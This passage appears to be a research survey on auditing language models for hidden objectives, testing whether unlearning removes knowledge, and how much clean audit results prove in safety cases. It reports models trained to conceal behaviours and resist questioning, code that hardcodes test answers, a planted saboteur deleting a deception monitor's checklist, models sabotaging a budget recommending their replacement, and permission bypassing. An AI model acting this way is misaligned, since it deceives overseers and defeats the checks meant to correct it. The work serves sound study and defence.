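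But a simpler method, semantic search, worked equally well. It ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and it also returned the documents about biases when the researchers used the same sentence as the query. The sentence and the documents are both about unintended behaviour in AI systems, so finding the documents did not require any information from inside the model.

The SAE does better than semantic search in a harder comparison. If the query is the text of a chocolate omelette recipe, semantic search returns other recipes. But while the model wrote such a recipe, SAE features for reward-model biases were active alongside the expected features for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and established that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence that an SAE can connect odd behaviour to its cause when a search of the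 data cannot. However, the SAE had an advantage because its own training data included the documents about the biases, which gave it a chance to learn features for them.

The researchers also found a way to elicit hints of the hidden objective without looking inside the model. They had trained the model not to reveal the objective when writing as the assistant. When they made it write the user's messages as well, it sometimes produced questions that came close to revealing the objective.

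### An open copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released the trained model. They used the same documents about biases but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the other. For each prompt, they paired the answers that exploited the most biases with those that exploited the fewest. They held out five biases by removing every training example to which any of them applied. The model still began to exploit these biases more often, which supports the claim that it had learned a general objective.

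A model trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers generalised less well to the held-out biases. Two models can therefore behave alike on their training cases while only one has anything resembling an objective, and an auditor who looked only at those cases could not tell which one it was.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to resist questioning. It then almost never confessed, even when the AI system questioning it already knew the secret. Making the model write the user's side also stopped working. In the original game, that method had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and asking the model to complete a description of the assistant's strange behaviour had done so in 11.4 per cent.

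They then examined the model with a public SAE that had been trained without the documents. They summed each feature's activation over all the prompts, at the marker where the assistant's answer begins, and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active where the model exploited a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population, wrote unnecessary decimal places or recommended a film. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. These behaviours seem to be connected inside the model, although nobody had labelled them for the SAE.

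An auditor might still not have recognised the feature. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, such as chemistry, and sometimes to text about machine learning. A label based on those texts would not have suggested a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

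### Replacing the human teams

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore gave the original game to AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use an SAE. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so these figures may be too high.

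Agents can also repeat an audit with and without a particular tool to measure what the tool contributes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes tests by including the expected answers instead of solving the problem.

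The models learned each behaviour in one of two ways. Some were trained on 40,000 documents describing tests in which a fictional model had shown the behaviour. Others were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The models were also trained to hide the behaviour, again in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised answers that did. Combining the teaching and concealment methods produced four versions of each of the 14 behaviours.

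The auditing agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model and received one extra tool in most of the tests. At the end of a run it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten predictions to believe.

White-box tools use a model's weights and activations, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. The white-box tools included SAEs, steering vectors, activation oracles and the logit lens. Activation oracles are language models that describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens applies a model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which words those activations make most likely. The table gives the average effect of the white-box tools, compared with conversation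 alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change in the agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | Almost none, about 34% in both cases |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Looking inside the models helped with only one class of them, and the best black-box tools did better even there. Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using conversation alone. Three simple black-box tools let the agent write the first words of the model's answer, make the model write the user's message, or make it continue plain text. These tools did no better than conversation when the agent had to operate them itself, but success rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the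 results.

This comparison is somewhat uneven because the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles read the model's activations on 50 fixed, general prompts, while the improved black-box tools could generate prompts to suit the agent's current suspicion. Part of the black-box tools' advantage may come from covering more relevant situations. Their gains were also concentrated in the models trained on documents. Such a model can reproduce what it read about its own behaviour when made to continue plain text, but this would not work on a model that acquired a flaw without reading about it. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

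### When a useful clue does not help

Some tools gave informative results that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In the model that put expected test answers into its code, the SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a relevant clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded test answers. It is easier to confirm that a clue fits a hypothesis than to think of the right hypothesis.

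Agents also made poor use of their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, a good tool, the agent never used it. One steering tool was meant to make the model more honest, but it often made the model admit to faults it did not have. The agent then investigated these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

An SAE clearly helped in one case. A model trained on documents expressed scepticism whenever it discussed specific laws to regulate AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. With the SAE, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the improved black-box tools.

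None of the white-box tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the improved black-box tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

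A more capable agent might close some of this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. But the gap matters for any claim that a tool "reveals" a hidden objective, because the researchers who judge a tool's output, unlike an auditor, usually know the objective already.

### Separating internal evidence from good questions

A white-box tool can appear to uncover something that asking the model a few questions would have revealed anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that follow hidden rules. Each model receives ten facts about a case and answers yes or no, and its rule depends on one to four of those facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on the level of oversight, the estimated risk and whether the system keeps a log.

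A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, and a third learned no explanation. The rest learned to give a confident explanation based on facts the rule does not use. The auditor, an AI model, saw a model's decisions in ten cases and could also receive the output of one tool for those cases. It then had to state the rule, and another AI model applied the stated rule to 90 other cases.

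Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help:

(best accuracy with the tool) − (best accuracy without it) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

A tool's value to an auditor depends on what the auditor already has. Suppose the auditor has ten of a model's known decisions and the model's explanation, and wants to predict its decision in a new case. The tool adds only the information about that decision that the ten decisions, the explanation and the new case don't already give. If the tool only repeats what the explanation contains, it adds no information, and even a perfect auditor gains nothing from it.

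The table shows how accurately the auditor predicted the new decisions. Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributes to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

| Evidence in addition to the ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Models with a true explanation | Models with a false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
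| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| None, but the auditor is a program that knows the form of the rule | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. When it gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching added about four or five points to the auditor's accuracy, while the logit lens and the SAE added almost nothing. Relevance patching was also much better at picking out the facts the rule depended on. For models with no explanation, it raised the auditor's score from 61.6 to 78.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding the right facts with avoiding wrong ones. The auditor still had trouble working out the rule's exact thresholds, which limited the gain in accuracy.

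The auditor in the last row of the table is an ordinary program that sees only the ten decisions and searches for decision trees that fit them. Knowing the form of the rule helped about half as much as the best internal tool when models gave no explanation or a true one, and almost as much when they gave a false one. Someone auditing a real model for hidden objectives would not know what form those objectives take.

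Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools had measured. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only about 2 per cent in scores from the logit lens. Which fact was being scored explained 47 per cent of the variation in the logit lens scores. Like a probe, the logit lens showed what information the model had about the case, without showing whether or how the model used it.

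The models are small and their rules are artificial, so a tool that works on them might not work on other models. Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures are more informative, because most of the tools did not help even in a simple setting. That argument holds only if these models are no harder to interpret than ordinary ones.

### Do planted flaws resemble acquired ones?

All of these results come from flaws that researchers added through a short period of extra training on one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training can leave an obvious mark. They ran a model before and after the extra training on 10,000 texts unrelated to it and calculated

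δ(j) = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)]

where h(j) is the activation vector at the middle layer for the token in position j. They did this for the first five tokens of each text. They then used a technique that translates a vector into words, and they also added multiples of δ to the model's activations while it wrote. One model had learned to love cats from training on lists of numbers. When they added δ and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

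An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With at most five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91 per cent of them. A second agent, which didn't have the results, succeeded for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first agent gave a nearly complete description for only 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

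Minder and colleagues explain the mark as overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the model before training. The replacement made the models worse at predicting the special training texts, as expected. In two of the three models they tested, it also improved predictions on ordinary text.

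Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training mostly removed the mark. With equal amounts of special and ordinary text, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably, although one model also absorbed fewer of the false facts it was supposed to learn. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no mark. A planted flaw can therefore be unusually easy to find, because narrow training adds much of it as one constant direction. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared, which a developer usually has but an outside auditor may not.

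This may help explain the uneven results in *AuditBench*. White-box tools did not help with the models trained on conversations, which had seen as many ordinary conversations as special ones. But the two kinds of model also differ in other ways that might explain the results.

Planting a flaw in a model can also make it harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, used DPO to retrain 80 of the *Pando* models with the same hidden rules. The original versions had reached only 86 per cent of the untrained model's score for conversation quality, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from a normal model's. Retraining largely repaired this damage, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Its poor result in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect damage to the models, but this evidence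 is a correlation, and the researchers do not claim to have shown what caused the improvement.

They also trained models to have one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Without internal tools, the agent succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. The effect of realism was less consistent. For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens described in the previous section showed more relevant words in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge. For a gender bias, it showed fewer in models that had kept more of their ability to converse. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a real flaw would be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

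Wang and colleagues disagree with Minder and colleagues about the remedy. In all six comparisons they made, mixing in ordinary conversations made a model's reasoning look less natural, because it picked up the style of the added text. They recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back:

W_new = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

In the example they examined most closely, setting q to 0.8 kept the planted behaviour about as frequent as before and moved the model's medical accuracy and reasoning back towards normal. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour became too weak. Both recommendations may be right for their own cases, because the two groups studied different flaws and the medical models had shown hardly any of the mark that mixing is meant to remove.

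### White-box evidence about released models

Developers also use tools that look inside the models they release. Anthropic reports such results in its system cards, which describe the testing of new models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites claims from recent cards, including one that a model viewed its bypassing of permissions as a legitimate strategy and another that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour.

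These claims are about what a model believed, but they also suggest why it acted as it did. The first is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions in place had it thought bypassing them was illegitimate. Nobody can check that by reading activations alone, so Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on causal claims they could check.

An AI system searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names. The researchers measured how often each behaviour occurred in 30 answers to every edited prompt. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus either read only the transcript or could also take five readings with an SAE, an activation oracle or a third tool that describes activations in words.

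None of the tools made the predictor more accurate. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but these were normally visible in the transcript already. The output almost never included the causal link between them. In the coding example, a tool's description helped the predictor see that the names had caused the behaviour, but in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

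Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with specially trained models. The tools' failure here is a reason to doubt that success on planted flaws extends to behaviour a model acquired in ordinary training. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden objective, so the type of flaw may not fully explain the difference in results. The behaviours were also simpler than those in system cards, and a model might represent a complicated deception more distinctly than a coding mistake.

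Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also point out that most case studies in system cards do not report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell how much the internal evidence added.

### Behavioural audits of released models

Anthropic's pre-release audits also rely heavily on behaviour. One of the main tools is Petri. According to Anthropic, researchers write short instructions for a scenario, an AI agent acts it out with the model under test, and another AI model scores the transcript.

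Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to classify the five models.

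The auditor classified all of them correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitored AI systems for signs of deception. The saboteur got it running again by deleting the list of signs to look for. The automated report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The AI agent had flagged clear examples of sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its averages and summary covered thousands of transcripts and did not reflect these examples. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less.

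The result is encouraging for cases where a model sabotages work openly, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model that hid its sabotage or recognised the test would be harder to catch. The audit also missed some easy evidence. When the researchers had one saboteur continue the phrase "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic. Getting this answer took an unusual prompt but no access to activations.

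*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), a similar audit published by Google DeepMind, placed the company's Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces that gave them an incentive to sabotage their task or its safeguards. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. The researchers attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, with models taking a role too far or pursuing a goal too hard.

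They reached this explanation partly by changing the scenarios and running them again. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing hints that encouraged misbehaviour tended to reduce sabotage to nearly zero. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent of runs.

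Auditors can use such an experiment to directly answer the kind of causal question that could not be answered with the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study. But they can only use it to explain misbehaviour they have already elicited from the model. If none of the 17 scenarios triggers an objective, they have no behaviour to explain, and looking inside the model would be one of the few ways left to find the objective.

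## How much does a clean test result prove?

When an audit finds no hidden objective, either the model has none or the audit missed it. The same doubt remains when nobody can get an unlearned model to produce the deleted knowledge, or when a monitor for deception raises no alarm. A positive result can be conclusive. If a model that has unlearned a set of birthdays is retrained on some of them and then recalls the others, the information was still in its weights, however many other attempts to extract it failed.

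A positive result is conclusive only if the test itself could not have produced it. Lo and colleagues retrained their pruned models on thousands of labelled place names, so the models may have learned the concept again from those names. One steering tool in *AuditBench* made models generate admissions of faults they did not have.

Every real search for a concept in a model covers only a sample of the places where it could be. If each concept had its own unit, developers could prove that a concept was absent by checking every unit. The Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues trained has 65,536 MLP neurons, which a computer could ablate one at a time. But if a model holds two copies of a fact, ablating either one may change nothing, so the search also has to cover pairs. This model has about 2.1 billion pairs of neurons and about 47 trillion groups of three. A concept can also lie along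 any of infinitely many directions.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that capabilities are harder to remove than facts. A capability such as writing software exploits combines knowledge from several fields, so it is spread more widely across a model's parameters. A model may also rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge that unlearning left in place.

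### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

The ideal result of unlearning is the model that developers would have obtained by training from scratch without the forget set:

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F)

Here D is the full training data, F is the forget set, A is the training procedure and U is the unlearning procedure. Training involves random choices, so the two sides should match in the range of models they produce, even though individual weights can differ.

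An unlearned model should score the same on a test of the forgotten knowledge as a model trained without the hazardous documents, and that score may be above chance. Suppose the model trained without them scores 33 per cent on a four-option test, where chance is 25 per cent, because general knowledge lets it rule out some wrong options. An unlearned model that scores 25 per cent has probably lost some of that general knowledge. A score of 10 per cent over many questions would be evidence that the hazardous knowledge remains, because a model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

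Matching the retrained model's score is still weak evidence of removal. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model imitated an English-only model almost perfectly, yet it relearned Korean much faster. A more informative measure is

relearning ratio = (training the unlearned model needs) / (training the retrained model needs)

where both models train on the same data until they reach the same loss. A ratio well below 1 means that the unlearned model had a head start. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, the ratio was about 0.15 for RMU and 1.1 for SGTM, measured against the weakly filtered model. The comparison matters because some subjects are easy to learn from scratch, so fast relearning alone would not show that anything had survived.

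A ratio above 1 may only mean that the unlearning damaged the model so much that it learns everything slowly. A ratio near 1 is a clean result, but only from a single test, and other training data or a different learning rate might reveal a head start. The comparison is also expensive, because it requires retraining a model without the hazardous data. A developer who could afford to do that for a frontier model could simply release the retrained model, so researchers usually make the comparison on small models and have to assume that the result carries over.

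Even the retrained model might be dangerous if it can work out what it was never taught. Barez and colleagues therefore want to test whether a model can rebuild a capability indirectly or by combining what it still knows, and whether someone can deliberately recover it. They add that most current measurements are taken immediately after unlearning and show little about what happens during longer use.

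### Asking in several steps

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests some of these indirect routes, using questions that depend on a forgotten fact without stating it. For example, if a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the benchmark asks on which continent he held citizenship. A model that had lost the fact would have to guess.

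The benchmark uses six forms of reasoning, including following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives and working backwards from a false consequence. Qian and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They measured the relative fall in accuracy:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

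Forget quality varied widely with the form of the question. After task-vector unlearning on the smallest model, it was 63.5 per cent on questions that chained facts together but 27.6 per cent on questions that required backward reasoning. Testing only direct questions and simple chains would have made the method look much more thorough than it was.

Qian and colleagues then took the questions each model no longer answered correctly and tried to recover the answers without supplying new information. Their three methods were quantization, repeating the question's key words, and sampling answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one. If a forgotten answer still has a 30 per cent chance and "I don't know" has 70 per cent, a test that takes the most likely answer will never reveal the forgotten one, but ten random samples would include it at least once 97 per cent of the time.

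The table shows the share of answers recovered from the largest model, Qwen3-32B, for each unlearning method. PALU makes the model less certain at the start of an answer, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

| Recovery method and type of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | RMU | PALU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
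| Random sampling, direct | 82.6% | 39.0% | 32.5% | 33.7% | 30.3% | 90.8% |
| Random sampling, multi-step | 87.5% | 47.0% | 37.2% | 42.1% | 47.3% | 90.8% |
| Quantization, direct | 77.7% | 86.9% | 56.8% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quantization, multi-step | 85.7% | 87.4% | 56.0% | 19.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Repeated key words, direct | 95.0% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 28.9% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Repeated key words, multi-step | 93.3% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 39.9% | 0.0% |

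Across all three models, the recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions in 40 of 54 comparisons, lower in 12 and equal in two. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves the knowledge around it intact.

Many of the differences are only a few percentage points, and guessing may explain some of them. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that knew nothing about Louis Joseph would guess the right continent more often than the right country. Testing a model that had never learned the facts would show how large this effect is. The high recovery rates for direct questions are stronger evidence that knowledge remained.

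A low recovery rate can also mean that unlearning damaged the model's ability to reason. On the smallest model, PALU resisted recovery better than any other method, but it halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. A model that can no longer reason in several steps will fail multi-step questions even if it still holds the facts.

### No leaks in 200 attempts

Repeated tests can't prove that a model never leaks, but they can limit how often it does. Suppose that each attempt to extract a piece of knowledge succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no leaks in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 200 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent:

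(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

If the true leak rate were above 1.5 per cent, a clean run of 200 attempts would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A clean run of that length is therefore still consistent with about 15 leaks in 1,000 attempts. After n clean attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 3/n, so it would take about 30,000 clean attempts to lower the bound to one leak in 10,000.

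Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that a failure can be too rare to appear in tests and still common enough to happen when many people use the model. If the failure is catastrophic, it may only need to happen one time to do serious harm.

The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. If the 200 attempts are ten questions in 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten attempts and the bound is 26 per cent. Asking the same question 200 times and always taking the model's most likely answer counts as only one attempt.

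Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if later users do something different. A clean result on 200 direct questions gives no bound on leaks through multi-step questions or after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new tests. It now recommends that tests match real use in the kinds of task and their length.

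### An audit that finds nothing

An audit's clean result is worth more if the audit usually finds hidden behaviours when they exist. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose also that the audit finds 46.9 per cent of hidden behaviours, the rate that white-box tools reached on their most favourable group of models in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden behaviour is

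(0.10 × 0.531) / (0.10 × 0.531 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.056

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden behaviour. The audit would find about 47 of these and miss 53. The 900 harmless models would also pass, so 53 of the 953 models with clean results, or 5.6 per cent, would have a hidden behaviour.

The clean result lowers the risk by a little less than half. To bring it below 1 per cent, the audit would have to find about 91 per cent of hidden behaviours. False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence, because fewer harmless models pass. If the audit wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless models, the risk after a clean result would be 6.9 per cent.

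The starting probability matters just as much. Someone who initially put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 50 per cent would still put it at 35 per cent after the same clean audit. Nobody knows the right starting figure for a frontier model, or how often auditors find flaws that nobody planted, so the calculation is most useful for comparing audits and checking whether a safety claim goes beyond the evidence.

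### When several clean results count as one

Further audits can lower the risk, provided they miss different things. The table continues the example with audits that each find 46.9 per cent of hidden behaviours and raise no false alarms.

| Number of clean audits | Remaining risk if failures are independent | Remaining risk if all audits miss the same behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
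| 2 | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 5.6% |

Most combinations of tools fall between the two columns, but tools that read the same representation are likely to be near the right-hand one. For example, a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens may all read the activations of a single layer. When they do, all three will miss an objective that exists only as a habit, with no representation in that layer. In tests of unlearning, RMU can defeat both direct questions and linear probes, because both depend on the activations it scrambles.

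Methods work better together when they depend on different parts of the process. Auditors can search the training data, change a scenario and run it again, retrain the weights, and read the activations. After unlearning by attention shifting on Qwen3-32B, quantization and repeated key words recovered none of the direct answers, but random sampling recovered 90.8 per cent. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on direct questions by only 16 per cent, so relatively few answers were involved. Even so, someone who used only the first two methods would have wrongly concluded that the answers were gone.

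Very different methods can still share a weakness. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass every behavioural audit, however varied the scenarios. Researchers can check for shared weaknesses by testing two methods on the same model organisms. If each method misses 53 per cent of the planted flaws and their failures are independent, about 28 per cent of the flaws should be missed by both. A much higher figure would mean that the second method adds little. This comparison covers only planted flaws, and the two methods might have more misses in common on flaws that arise in ordinary training.

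### Clean results in a safety case

Someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is good enough. Other industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

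In a safety case, a clean test result can support only a limited claim, such as "direct questions extract this knowledge in fewer than 1.5 per cent of attempts". The developer then has to argue that this is enough, for example because users cannot fine-tune the model and other safeguards would catch indirect questions. If the developer releases the weights, that argument fails even though the test result is the same.

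The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it cannot cause the harm in question. AISI, the UK government's AI security institute, considered capability tests sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, while models lacked the necessary abilities. For more capable models, developers have to show that a model which could cause harm will not do so. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* announced a 2024 attempt to outline such an argument, written with researchers from AISI and several other organisations, and acknowledged that the work lacked details crucial to a strong case.

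Unlearning can support a claim about what a model can do, but Barez and colleagues argue that it cannot be a complete solution. They also observe that privacy law treats deletion as all or nothing, while existing checks give only probabilistic guarantees. Their point about privacy applies to hazardous knowledge too, since a safety case that describes the knowledge only as "deleted" leaves out how much uncertainty remains.

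In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later deployment. They call for monitors that catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

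Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes how OpenAI would challenge its own arguments. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader could each veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all affected runs. These rules suit this kind of evidence well, because one new finding can overturn a conclusion that rests on many clean results. The dissenting report could also reduce a danger raised in the discussion to which Clymer contributed, that people asked to argue for safety will reason towards the answer they want.

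Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about its reliance on listing risks. A team can check every item and still miss a danger that nobody listed. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give developers more positive findings to learn from.

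By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company combines several layers of protection to depend less on any single one. The layers are not fully independent. OpenAI notes that monitors work better when a model states an intention to cheat in its reasoning, so a model that left out such intentions could weaken every layer that relies on reading them.

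OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) considers them good choices but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of recorded incidents is good evidence only if an incident would have been noticed. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.
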